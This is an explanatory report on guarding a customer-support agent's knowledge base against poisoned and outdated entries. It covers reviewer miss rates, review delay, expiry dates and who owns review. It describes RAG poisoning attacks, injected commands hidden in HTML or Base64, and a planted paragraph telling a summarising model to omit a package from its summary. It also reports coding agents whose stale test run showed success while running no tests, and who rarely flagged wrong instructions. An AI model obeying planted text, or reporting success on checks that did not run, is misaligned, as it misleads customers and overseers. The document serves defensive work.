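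The engineer explains that a contractor wrote both the guide and the package. The new package is genuine, but Tarnpay will support the old one for another year, and nobody meant to delete the sentence about verification. No attacker was involved, yet the agent would have rushed customers into installing code from a personal account. The reviewer rejects this version and asks for a new one once Tarnpay has moved the package to its own account.

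A reviewer's checks work only if they use contact details that didn't come with the contribution, because an attacker who supplies a false phone number will also answer the call. Two websites that repeat the same announcement should count as one source.

Reviewers should check deprecation claims separately because CorruptRAG also presents the truth as outdated. A real deprecation is usually recorded somewhere the contributor doesn't control, such as release notes. If reviewers can't find such a record, they should hold the contribution.

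Viewing the extracted text is even more important for web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion URLs and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions, about 70 percent of them in parts of the HTML that a browser doesn't display. Reviewers also can't read text encoded in Base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits. AWS suggests running a language detector, because a low confidence score can reveal such a passage.

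Finally, the reviewer records the text's hash, her sources, the decision and the reason. She might write, "Rejected. Package is on a personal account. Tarnpay confirmed by phone that the old one stays supported. Verification warning missing." When the corrected guide arrives, a colleague can check those points first. If the note only said "suspicious", the colleague would have to start again.

### Rare targets

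Most of what reviewers read is harmless, and people often miss things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The miss rate was 7 percent when half the pictures contained a tool and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

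Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

The effect seems to be worse for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from millions of searches. The searches came from a game in which players look for illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. At the support company, the rate of hostile contributions is 4 in 1,800, or 0.22 percent.

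Mitroff says the players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared. A reviewer who sees fake packages every month might therefore still miss a deleted safety warning, which is a good reason to check for changes separately.

Signal detection theory describes what goes wrong. It separates how well a person can tell hostile from harmless items, *d*′, from how much evidence the person wants before calling something hostile, *c*:

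*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

Here *H* is the share of hostile items the reviewer catches, *F* is the share of harmless items she wrongly flags, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 3 and a *c* of 0 misses 7 percent of hostile items and wrongly flags 7 percent of harmless ones. If her *c* rises to 0.98, she misses 30 percent and wrongly flags 0.7 percent. Her *d*′ hasn't changed, so she is just as good at telling hostile items from harmless ones, but the higher *c* means she is more reluctant to reject anything.

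Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, *c* rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while *d*′ didn't change significantly. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

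Immediate feedback after every item made the shift larger, probably because it repeatedly confirmed that nothing had been there. The support company should therefore not use its review screen to congratulate people each time they approve something harmless.

Rarity also matters for the screening threshold, because lowering the threshold to flag more contributions could mean stopping fewer attacks. In the earlier example, about one flagged contribution in eleven was hostile at the high threshold. At the low threshold it was about one in 93, close to the 1 percent in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. If reviewers missed 30 percent of hostile contributions at the low threshold, they would stop about 2.7 of the 3.9 that the software flagged each week. At the high threshold, the software flagged 3.6 a week, and reviewers would stop more than 2.7 of them if they missed less than 24 percent.

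Even good reviewers add to the number that gets through. If they miss 10 percent of the hostile contributions flagged at the high threshold, then

3.6 × 0.10 × 52 ≈ 19

poisoned entries a year get past them, in addition to the 21 that the software never flags.

### Evidence from people who review text

All these experiments used pictures, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to text. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) groups overlooked typos with errors such as failing to see a cyclist at an intersection. That suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show that rarity makes readers miss hostile documents.

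Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails to test whether people miss more phishing emails when phishing is rare. Phishing emails made up 1, 3, 5 or 20 percent of what each group saw. Earlier research had reported this effect, but Wei found no significant difference in miss rates, *d*′ or *c*. This is weak evidence that rarity doesn't matter, because at 1 percent each participant sees very few phishing emails, so a real difference could easily go undetected. Many experiments avoid this problem by making attacks common. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, for example, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails and lists this among its limitations.

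Reviewers of text also miss things for reasons unrelated to rarity. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a code change of about 140 lines. Every change contained a security flaw, but the instructions didn't mention security. One version had an SQL injection flaw, a well-known mistake in which a program puts a user's input directly into a database command, and 52 of 80 reviewers found it. The other version failed to reject negative numbers, which let users gain an unfair advantage, and only 14 of 66 reviewers found that. After a warning that the code contained a vulnerability, 20 more people found the flaw in their version, but 60 still didn't.

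Many of those who missed the flaw said they had been looking for other kinds of mistakes. Instructions can help. In *Less is More* (2022), developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability than those without such instructions. That figure is probably an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. Braz and colleagues' "seven times" is also an odds ratio, for detection rates of 65 and 21 percent. The support company could ask its reviewers to decide whether a contribution is safe before they correct its grammar or style.

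*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests this more directly, using poisoned passages. Its attack takes a passage on the right subject, changes words so that the search ranks it highly while keeping the prose fluent, and then adds text supporting a false answer. Ten people with experience in language-processing research rated 600 passages, 150 of each kind below. The paper also tested a filter based on GPT-4.

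| Kind of passage | Flagged by people (%) | Flagged by GPT-4 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 7.3 | – |
| Attack by Zhong and colleagues | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| PoisonedRAG | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| SilentRetrieval | 14.7 | 14.2 |

People mostly caught the attacks that read badly. They flagged SilentRetrieval's passages about twice as often as harmless ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). They had to judge whether a passage seemed factual, not whether it was true, so the result shows how little reviewers catch by reading alone. It may overstate how much they catch, since three quarters of the passages were hostile.

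In a smaller test, three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience thought 78 percent of *SilentRetrieval* passages would survive an initial review, compared with 34 percent for PoisonedRAG. The test included no genuine passages, so there is no baseline.

No published test appears to measure how often people notice injected commands in documents, or how well reviewers find rare false statements when they can look things up. The checks in the Tarnpay example are therefore based on how the attacks work, so a company should measure whether its own reviewers find anything with them.

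### Planted test items

Planting hostile contributions as tests can make reviewers see them more often. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared on 10 percent of 250 ordinary screens. The researchers added 50 screens, each followed by feedback. About half the students saw these in a single block, with a T on 25 of them. The rest saw them scattered through the session, with a T on all 50. Both versions improved detection on the ordinary screens.

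False alarms stayed rare in both versions, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets led to more false alarms in an earlier study.

However, when people searched for two different letters, planting helped mainly with the letter the researchers planted more often. A company that plants only injected commands would probably get reviewers who are good mainly at finding those, so it also needs to plant wrong figures, deleted warnings and false claims that something is out of date.

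Becker and colleagues think that planting works because it makes targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the effect. The company would need to add about 22 planted items a week to the 200 real contributions in the high-consequence pile for planted items to make up 10 percent of it. These items can also help the company measure how much its reviewers miss.

### A second reviewer

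A second reviewer could catch what the first one missed. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. But Becker and colleagues describe one study in which the low-prevalence effect was smaller with two readers and another in which it was not. In the second study, the two people searched together, so they may have influenced each other.

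Independence makes a large difference. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of hostile contributions and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If each of two reviewers has a 30 percent chance of missing a problem (*m* = 0.30), the chance that both miss it is 9 percent if their misses are independent and 19.5 percent if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.5. Raters in the SilentRetrieval study agreed fairly well (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a well-written false statement would probably fool both reviewers.

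It therefore makes sense to give the two reviewers different work. One goes through the external checks, while the other sees only the changes and asks why anybody would make them. Neither sees the other's notes before deciding, and either can hold the contribution. Double review of all 200 contributions would take up to twice the reading time, so the company could limit it to changes in payment details, packages and security contacts.

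### Breaks, delays and better questions

There is less evidence on how long a review session should last. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted items to notice when a reviewer's performance drops and they need a break. The support company could start with one-hour sessions, though that length is only a guess, and compare how often reviewers catch planted items early and late in each session.

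A timer that disables the approve button for half a minute probably won't help much. Becker and colleagues list forced delays among the measures that have failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, along with eye-tracking feedback that showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

Changing the question looked more promising. When researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, the effect disappeared, but it returned when people then had to decide whether their pick really was a target. A reviewer could similarly name the most doubtful claim in every contribution, whether or not it seems hostile, and then use an outside source rather than their own impression to decide whether the claim really is a problem. Nobody seems to have tried this with documents.

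### Hiding the machine's score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Researchers know it well from aviation and medicine, but it is unclear how strongly it affects people who review documents for an AI agent. Caruso and colleagues mention computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that can change the low-prevalence effect, but they didn't measure how much people defer to them.

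At the support company, the greatest danger is that a hostile contribution in the high-consequence pile gets a low risk score. Detectors of injected commands give low scores to plain false statements, and a reviewer who sees "risk: 2 percent" has little reason to call the supplier. In the study by Braz and colleagues, eight people who missed the less familiar flaw said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Highlighting a passage might similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from the real problem.

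The company can hide the score and highlights until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision and a reason. After seeing them, the reviewer can change the decision, and the system keeps both versions. If reviewers usually switch to agree with the software and are often wrong when they do, the company has evidence of automation bias among its own staff.

Flagged contributions should go into the same queue as the 200, because a separate queue would reveal which ones the software had flagged. However, a reviewer may then spend several minutes looking for something the software could have shown them immediately. For a long manual, the company might accept that delay only in the top tier.

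### Language models as assistants

A language model can do some of the preparation, such as listing the claims in a long manual, finding existing entries that contradict them and translating a supplier's text. The reviewer then spends more time on outside sources.

A general-purpose model is a poor choice for deciding whether to accept a contribution. In the SilentRetrieval test, GPT-4 flagged almost the same share of the best-written attack as people did, so it may have similar blind spots. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't give GPT-4's false-positive rate. AWS also warns that capable general-purpose models give attackers more to exploit, since their developers haven't tuned them to detect these attacks.

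The contribution may also contain text aimed at the assistant. For example, a paragraph in the Tarnpay guide could claim that a security team has already verified the package and that summaries should leave it out. If the assistant complied, its summary would omit the item the reviewer most needed to check. This omission would be harder for her to catch than a false sentence, which she could at least see and question.

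The company can limit this risk by having an ordinary program extract every link, package name, command and account number. The program doesn't follow instructions in the text, so its list can be used to check the model's. If the model's list leaves out something the program found, a second person reviews the contribution. The model has no tools and can't write to the live index, and another ordinary program does the registry lookups.

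The review screen can also link each claim in the model's list to the sentence it came from and mark any changed sentence that the list doesn't cover. That makes omissions visible, but the model can still describe a sentence wrongly, so the reviewer has to read the changed text, preferably before the summary.

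## Review delay against out-of-date knowledge

Every check described so far takes time, and while a correct update waits, the agent either answers from the old entry or has no entry at all. Suppose the support company moves its card settings to a new menu on Monday, and a customer posts the new steps that afternoon. If a reviewer approves the post on Thursday, everyone who asks before then gets directions that no longer work. An old price can cost a customer money, and old security advice can leave a known vulnerability unfixed. The company therefore has to weigh the harm from entries it didn't review properly against the harm from review delay, the time between a contribution's arrival and when the agent can read it.

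### What an out-of-date entry does

A model that can answer a question correctly on its own often gets it wrong when a search returns an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. Among the questions each model answered correctly without any document, adding one outdated document made 30 percent of Llama's answers and 37 percent of Qwen's wrong. When the prompt also instructed the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Error rates were lowest for software questions, at 17 to 35 percent even with that instruction.

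Those Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, but GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a smaller stress test. The support company's agent will probably do worse, because no model learned the company's current prices and menus in training. Without a correct answer of its own, the agent will mostly repeat the entry.

An outdated entry can still mislead a model when the current entry is beside it. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about facts that changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. An answer scored 1 if it was right, 0 if the model said it didn't know and −1 if it was wrong. Given the right passage and two related passages without the answer, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 88.7 percent. Given the right passage and an outdated one, it averaged 73.0 percent, although the prompt dated each passage and told the model to prefer the latest.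 The smaller Llama 8B fell from 84.5 to 50.9 percent. The models gave more wrong answers when the search returned only outdated text than when it returned nothing useful, because with nothing useful they tended to say they didn't know.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which presents an alternative memory system, reports that ordinary retrieval gave an outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time when the model had to answer. The publishing program therefore replaces an old version instead of adding the new one beside it.

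Coding agents can lose less from out-of-date knowledge, because the files they work on often contradict a stale instruction. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three real instructions that had gone out of date in open-source projects: a test command, a file location and a procedure. Two Claude models tried to fix 22 bugs with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed, in a total of 732 runs, and fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions. Sonnet 5.5 needed 7.8 tool calls with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The researchers detected no other difference in effort between the stale and corrected versions of an instruction.

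The same runs also show that a stale instruction can fail while appearing to succeed. The old test folder no longer existed, so the documented command ran no tests, but the way the agents ran it made the system report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the repair ran no tests. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a more lasting error, in which an outdated specification led an agent to route a game's damage calculations through code that the project had already replaced. A support agent has little chance of noticing a wrong price in a help article, because the error doesn't produce even an empty test run.

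Current documentation helps, though perhaps less than hoped. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier work in which retrieval improved coding success by up to 13.5 percent on Rust interfaces the model hadn't seen.

Review is also only part of the delay. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) simulated a company's changing software licences, prices and contracts. Their system refreshed its copy of fast-changing data daily, prices weekly and contracts monthly. After 28 days, 4 of 180 answers were wrong because the data had changed since the last refresh, compared with 45 without scheduled refreshes. If the support company crawls a supplier's manual every 30 days, a change waits 15 days on average before it reaches the staging area, so shortening review by half a day will hardly matter. For a wiki that a connector copies within minutes, review accounts for nearly all of the delay.

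### How long the queue takes

Queueing theory gives a quick estimate of review delay. If a reviewer can clear μ contributions a day and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

The support company's 200 high-consequence contributions a week come to 40 per working day. If a reviewer can clear 50 a day, the average time from a contribution's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(50 − 40) = 0.1 working day, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. Flags from the screening software join the same queue.

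| Work in the queue | Arrivals a day | Average time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-consequence contributions only | 40 | 0.1 working day |
| The same, plus 40 flags a week (high threshold) | 48 | 0.5 working day |
| Slightly more work | 49.5 | 2 working days |
| High threshold, plus 22 planted test items a week | 52.4 | None: the backlog grows by 2.4 a day |
| High-consequence contributions, plus 93 flags a week (low threshold for unknown accounts only) | 58.6 | None: the backlog grows by 8.6 a day |

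Going from 40 to 48 arrivals increases the work by 20 percent but makes the delay five times as long. With one reviewer, the mixed threshold adds 172 contributions to the backlog in 20 working days, more than three days' work, so it is a worse choice than it seemed from the number of flags alone. Planted test items are worth having, but even they push the workload past this reviewer's limit.

Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average delay at 58.6 arrivals to about 15 minutes. The two reviewers would have nothing to review about 40 percent of the time. This spare time keeps the delay short, though it may look wasteful to a manager.

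The formula assumes that contributions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution. It gives a long-run average and applies only when contributions arrive more slowly than the reviewer can process them. Real contributions come in bursts. A product release brings dozens of corrections in the same week, so the delay is longest when the old entries are most wrong. If the reviewer has to call a supplier, the answer can also take a day, and the reviewer should set such items aside so that they don't block the others.

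Under the same assumptions, one contribution in twenty takes more than three times as long as the average, or more than a day and a half at 48 arrivals.

### When waiting is worth it

The company can compare the two costs for a single entry. Holding it for *d* days is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *s* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the entry is hostile, *q* the chance that waiting exposes a hostile one, *H* the loss if it gets through, and *s* the cost of each day without the update. Suppose *p* is 0.002, close to the 4 in 1,800 of the running example, *q* is 0.5, *H* is $50,000, and the company is considering a week's hold. The left side is $50, so waiting pays only if a day without the update costs less than about $7.

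Screening changes *p*, and so changes which updates are worth holding. At the high threshold, 3.6 of the 40 flagged contributions are hostile, so *p* is 0.09 and a week's hold is justified for any update worth less than about $320 a day. Only 0.4 of the roughly 1,760 unflagged contributions are hostile, so the limit for those drops to about 80 cents a day. It would be nearly $4 if the screen caught only about half the attacks, as it might with recent ones. The company should therefore hold what the software flags and publish most of the rest promptly.

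One might also want to hurry the entries that many customers need, since *s* is high for them. But a poisoned entry that many customers read does more damage too. If *n* customers a day get an answer from the entry, a stale answer costs *c*, a hostile one costs *h*, and a hostile entry stays for *T* days, then *s* = *nc* and *H* = *nTh*. The number of customers cancels out, leaving

*h* / *c* > *d* / (*pqT*)

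With the same *p* and *q*, a 7-day hold and a hostile entry that lasts 30 days, the right side is about 233, so the hold is justified only if a hostile answer is more than about 233 times as harmful as a stale one. A false bank account for refunds could easily be that harmful, but wrong directions to a menu wouldn't be.

*q* is the hardest number to estimate, because waiting exposes nothing unless someone examines the entry. If a private PDF sits in the staging area for a week and nobody opens it, *q* is zero and the company has gained nothing from the delay. When people do look, they tend to find the obvious problems early. If the first three days expose 45 percent of hostile entries and the next four only another 5 percent, the first three are worth up to $15 a day and the last four only $1.25 a day. The company should stop waiting once another day costs more than the loss it is likely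 to prevent.

### Reviewing first and publishing first on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has tried reviewing edits both before and after publication on a large scale. Its English edition publishes most edits immediately and removes the bad ones afterwards. A program called ClueBot NG scores new edits and automatically undoes those that look like vandalism. Honest edits appear without delay, but vandalism is public until the program or a person removes it. Automatic removal can also discourage honest newcomers.

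Other Wikipedia editions use FlaggedRevs, software that holds edits by new and unregistered users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers normally see the last approved version. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compares the 12 months before and after 17 language editions introduced the software. Because the editions differ greatly in size, the paper reports each change as a number of standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures.

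The number of bad edits visible to readers, counted as edits that were later reverted, fell by 1.78 standard deviations for unregistered users and by 1.27 for all users together. Some of this drop follows from the design, because readers never see an edit that a reviewer rejects. The measure also omits false statements that a reviewer approved and nobody later noticed, which are the mistakes that matter most in a knowledge store.

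Participation changed much less. Edits by unregistered users fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues say this drop doesn't survive their correction for multiple tests, although their p-value of 0.003 is below the corrected threshold they give. The other groups showed no clear immediate drop, and newcomers were slightly less likely to return. The study could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. It also found no clear improvement in the quality of what people submitted, which gives a company no reason to expect review to deter attackers.

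Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014), in *Accept, Decline, Postpone*, however, found that review made newcomers less productive in another part of Wikipedia, where volunteers review their drafts of whole articles. Both findings could be right, because someone who has written a whole article has more reason to resent a long wait than someone who corrected a date.

Despite the good figures, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped installing FlaggedRevs on new editions in 2017. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) studied why in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, using 67 documents and seven interviews. Volunteers disliked the new class of reviewers and disagreed about whether reviewers should check facts or only stop obvious vandalism. Hardly anyone maintained the software. Many editions also had too few reviewers to keep up, as the waiting times for pages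 with pending edits show.

| Wikipedia edition | Median wait | Wait exceeded by the slowest 5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Albanian | 2 days | 173 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

The table covers edits that were still waiting for review. Slow edits are overrepresented among these, so a typical edit probably waited less than the table suggests. Even so, the gap between editions is very large. The German edition had almost 20,000 people with review rights, and the Russian edition had about 2,400.

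Where the queue was long, the approved version of a page fell further and further out of date. One pending edit also held up every later edit to the same page, including those by trusted users. The support company can avoid this by letting reviewers approve each change separately, so a supplier's correction doesn't wait behind a stranger's edit.

Editors of some small Wikipedia editions asked to go back to showing readers the unreviewed version, which made vandalism visible again. English Wikipedia kept a limited form of the system, mainly for pages that attract a lot of vandalism but few edits. This selective use resembles the support company's risk tiers.

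### When the reader is an agent

Publishing edits before review suits Wikipedia because a bad edit usually does limited harm before someone undoes it. Readers who doubt a claim can check it elsewhere, and later visitors see the corrected page. But a support agent that reads a false refund policy may pay the refund immediately, and correcting the entry afterwards won't recover the money.

Even very fast removal can come too late for automated readers. In March 2026 an attacker published a compromised version of axios, a JavaScript package with over a hundred million downloads a week. *Patch Fast, But Let It Bake* (Heffner, 2026) reports that the compromised version infected the first machine about 89 seconds later.

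Publishing first also relies on readers who report or repair mistakes, and agents rarely do either unprompted. In tests by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents used an outdated path in 133 of the runs with stale instructions. Only 21 of their final messages mentioned the mismatch, none recommended correcting the instruction, and no agent edited the file. The agents had only been asked to fix a bug, so telling them to report wrong documentation might produce better results. The support company could have its agent send such reports to the staging area, where a person would see them.

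A store read only by agents therefore lacks much of the help that makes publishing before review work on Wikipedia. Publishing first can still be reasonable for entries that the agent only quotes, because a customer who reads the quotation can question it.

### Waiting periods for new packages

Software developers face a similar choice whenever a new version of a package appears. Installing it immediately brings the latest fixes, but an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account may have published it. Many developers now use a waiting period, often called a cooldown, during which their tools ignore a new version.

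William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025. Willison (2025), recommending Woodruff's post, explains that people usually spot a compromised version within hours, so a developer who waits a few days before installing a new version avoids it. Nesbitt (2026) reviewed support for cooldowns in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, and by then the main JavaScript and Python installation tools offered a setting for them. Willison reported that Dependabot, GitHub's update service, made a three-day cooldown the default in July 2026.

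The evidence on how fast people find bad versions comes mostly from famous cases. A forum comment by eranation says the bad versions of axios stayed up for about three hours, those of ua-parser-js for hours, those of node-ipc for days, and those of event-stream for more than two months. A week's wait would have been enough for all but event-stream. These examples are no basis for estimating *q*, because they leave out attacks that nobody has found. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against slower attacks, such as a hidden backdoor that stays inactive for a long time.

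The main objection to cooldowns is that waiting only helps if someone examines the package in the meantime. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls waiting a bet that somebody else will discover the problem. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this argument, but the blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, also doubts that cooldowns are a real solution. If every company waited a week and nobody examined the package, the attack would start a week later.

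But a waiting period gives security companies time to scan new versions as they appear, without installing them on machines that matter, so the first people to examine a version don't have to be harmed by it. The objection is stronger for attacks that become visible only when the code runs in a real company.

Waiting can also delay an urgent security fix. John Strand, quoted by ReversingLabs, raises this as an objection to cooldowns. Willison accepts the point but sees it as a reason to watch security advisories closely and install urgent fixes early. Some of the tools let developers exempt trusted packages from the wait.

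Whether a document is worth delaying depends on who else can see it. Everyone who installs a package version can inspect the same files, but a PDF that a customer sends to the support company has no other readers. Private uploads should go straight to screening and, where needed, to a reviewer. Public forum threads fall in between, because moderators and other users can see them, but a scanner built for malicious code won't notice that an article gives the wrong number of days. A few days is a reasonable wait between the two fetches of a crawled forum page and before accepting any new package that a contribution tells people to install.

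### Fast lanes, provisional entries and expiry dates

Some updates are too urgent for the ordinary queue, such as a supplier's warning about a security flaw or the withdrawal of a dangerous instruction. Reviewers can take these first without delaying the rest much. Suppose 5 of the 48 contributions that arrive each day are urgent, and the reviewer always takes an urgent one next. Under the usual queue assumptions, those 5 take about 20 minutes on average instead of four hours, and the other 43 take about 26 minutes longer than before.

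The fast lane should change only the order in which contributions are reviewed, not the checks themselves. Attackers will also claim urgency, especially those whose texts call the true answer outdated, so a contributor's own "urgent" label shouldn't be enough to qualify a contribution. The company could require a signed notice from the supplier, a matching entry in a public list of security flaws, or a report from its own staff. If too many contributions qualify, reviews in the fast lane will become slow too.

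An outdated entry should be replaced rather than just deleted whenever a correct version exists. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after an outdated procedure was deleted, but never did so after it was corrected. If the correct answer isn't known yet, the replacement can be a note that the old instruction no longer applies and that the agent should pass the question to a person.

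For less urgent material, the company can publish a provisional entry, which the agent may quote but not act on. The agent could then give customers an unconfirmed workaround from a forum, with a note that nobody at the company has tested it. While a provisional entry is in its context window, the agent has no permission to pay refunds or change accounts.

Provisional status reduces the harm caused by waiting for review, but the customer may still follow bad advice. Content that could have serious consequences if wrong should never be provisional, and neither should anything the screening software flagged. Provisional status mainly suits unflagged posts by unknown contributors, especially on subjects where the store has no other entry.

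Expiry dates deal with entries that were right when somebody approved them but have since gone out of date. Ahmed and colleagues found that showing a model when a document was written helped only a little on its own. They gave models the same old document with a current date either before or after the guidance changed. When the prompt also included the date the document stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 70B did so in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

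An entry should include an end date whenever the company knows one, such as "valid until 31 March" for a price. The publishing program should also hide the entry after that date, in case the model misreads the date.

Ranking newer entries higher is a poor substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine discount older pages, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88 to 50 percent. But the share with a correct document also fell, from 87 to 70 percent, because old pages can still be correct. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* proposes retiring a stored fact as soon as a newer one contradicts it, which nearly eliminated outdated answers in its own tests. In a knowledge base open to outsiders, that rule would let anyone retire a true fact by posting a newer false claim, so the support company should apply it only after the new text has passed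 review.

Most entries have no known end date, so the company has to choose when to check them again. As in the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the interval should match how fast the facts change, perhaps a week for prices and a year for a description of a basic feature. Events can also trigger a check. The software described in *Codified Context* warns a coding agent when source files have changed but the related documentation hasn't. The support company could similarly mark every entry about a product for checking when it releases a new version.

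Hiding an old version is safer than deleting it, because a reviewer may need to restore it. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support agent that searches only the latest snapshot of the knowledge base, while earlier snapshots remain stored.

Rechecking takes reviewers' time as well. If the support company has 2,600 high-consequence entries and a person checks each one once a year, that adds about 10 items per working day to the queue, for a total of 58. A single reviewer can clear only 50. The company can reduce the load by letting software renew entries when the text of their official source hasn't changed. It also needs to spread the expiry dates over the year, since entries approved in the same week would otherwise all come back together.

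## Who should own the review

With renewals included, 58 items a day now reach a reviewer who can clear 50. Somebody at the support company has to decide whether to hire a second reviewer, flag fewer contributions or let customers wait. Naming an owner for the knowledge base isn't enough, because "ownership" covers four duties that call for different skills. The guide from the invented supplier Tarnpay, which told customers to install a package from a personal account, involved all four.

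| Duty | The question in Tarnpay's case | What the person needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging truth | Is Tarnpay really dropping the old package? | Knowledge of the product and a contact at the supplier |
| Judging hostility | Why is the new package on a personal account? | Knowledge of how attacks work |
| Running the pipeline | Does the rejected version stay out of the live index? | Control of the staging area, the publishing program and the agent's permissions |
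| Answering for the loss | Who compensates customers if the agent gives them the wrong advice anyway? | A budget, and authority over the other three duties |

A contribution can pass one of these tests and fail another. Tarnpay's contractor was honest, but the guide was wrong. A security analyst may see no sign of an attack in a false statement that calls the truth outdated. A pipeline that works perfectly will still index a wrong refund policy.

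### What OWASP recommends

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes an entry on knowledge stores, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry recommends validating every document before it enters the store, accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, auditing the store regularly and keeping unchangeable logs of what searches retrieve. It doesn't assign this work to anyone.

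Taken literally, the rule about verified sources would exclude most forum posts by customers, so somebody has to decide whether the company makes an exception. The same list has a separate entry for data and model poisoning, which includes manipulated embedding data. If a company assigned poisoning to the people who manage its models and search to the people who manage its databases, it could find that neither group checks help articles for false information.

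On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications. It is written for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, who may not know whether a refund policy is right. The new edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. In the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, data and model poisoning is now fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, each one place lower than in 2025. It would be a mistake for a company to set its priorities by this ranking, because the list covers LLM applications in general, many of which don't accept outside contributions.

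### Experts who earn the right to publish

The people who know a subject are the obvious candidates for judging whether a contribution about it is true, and customer support has a well-developed method for giving them that job. In Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), the staff who solve customers' problems also write and correct the articles. The Consortium for Service Innovation, which maintains the method, now calls it Knowledge-Centered Success (*From Service to Success*, 2026).

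An older chapter on roles, the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 7.1*, compares the right to publish to a driving licence. Beginners, called candidates, write drafts that a coach or a more experienced colleague reviews. Contributors can approve articles in their own product area. Publishers can also make articles visible to customers and edit those already visible. Contributors and publishers should pass an exam, and those who repeatedly show poor judgement should lose their licence. These rights depend on skill, not job title. Even a publisher usually can't delete a public article alone, because the effects of a deletion are hard to assess.

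Each article also has a confidence state, as defined in the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.2*. The first two columns below come from KCS, and the third is one way to apply the states to the support agent.

| State | Meaning | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work in progress | The article describes a problem but has no solution yet | Nothing |
| Not validated | It has a solution, but staff aren't confident in it or it doesn't meet the writing standard | Quote it as unconfirmed, if it is low-consequence and the screening software didn't flag it |
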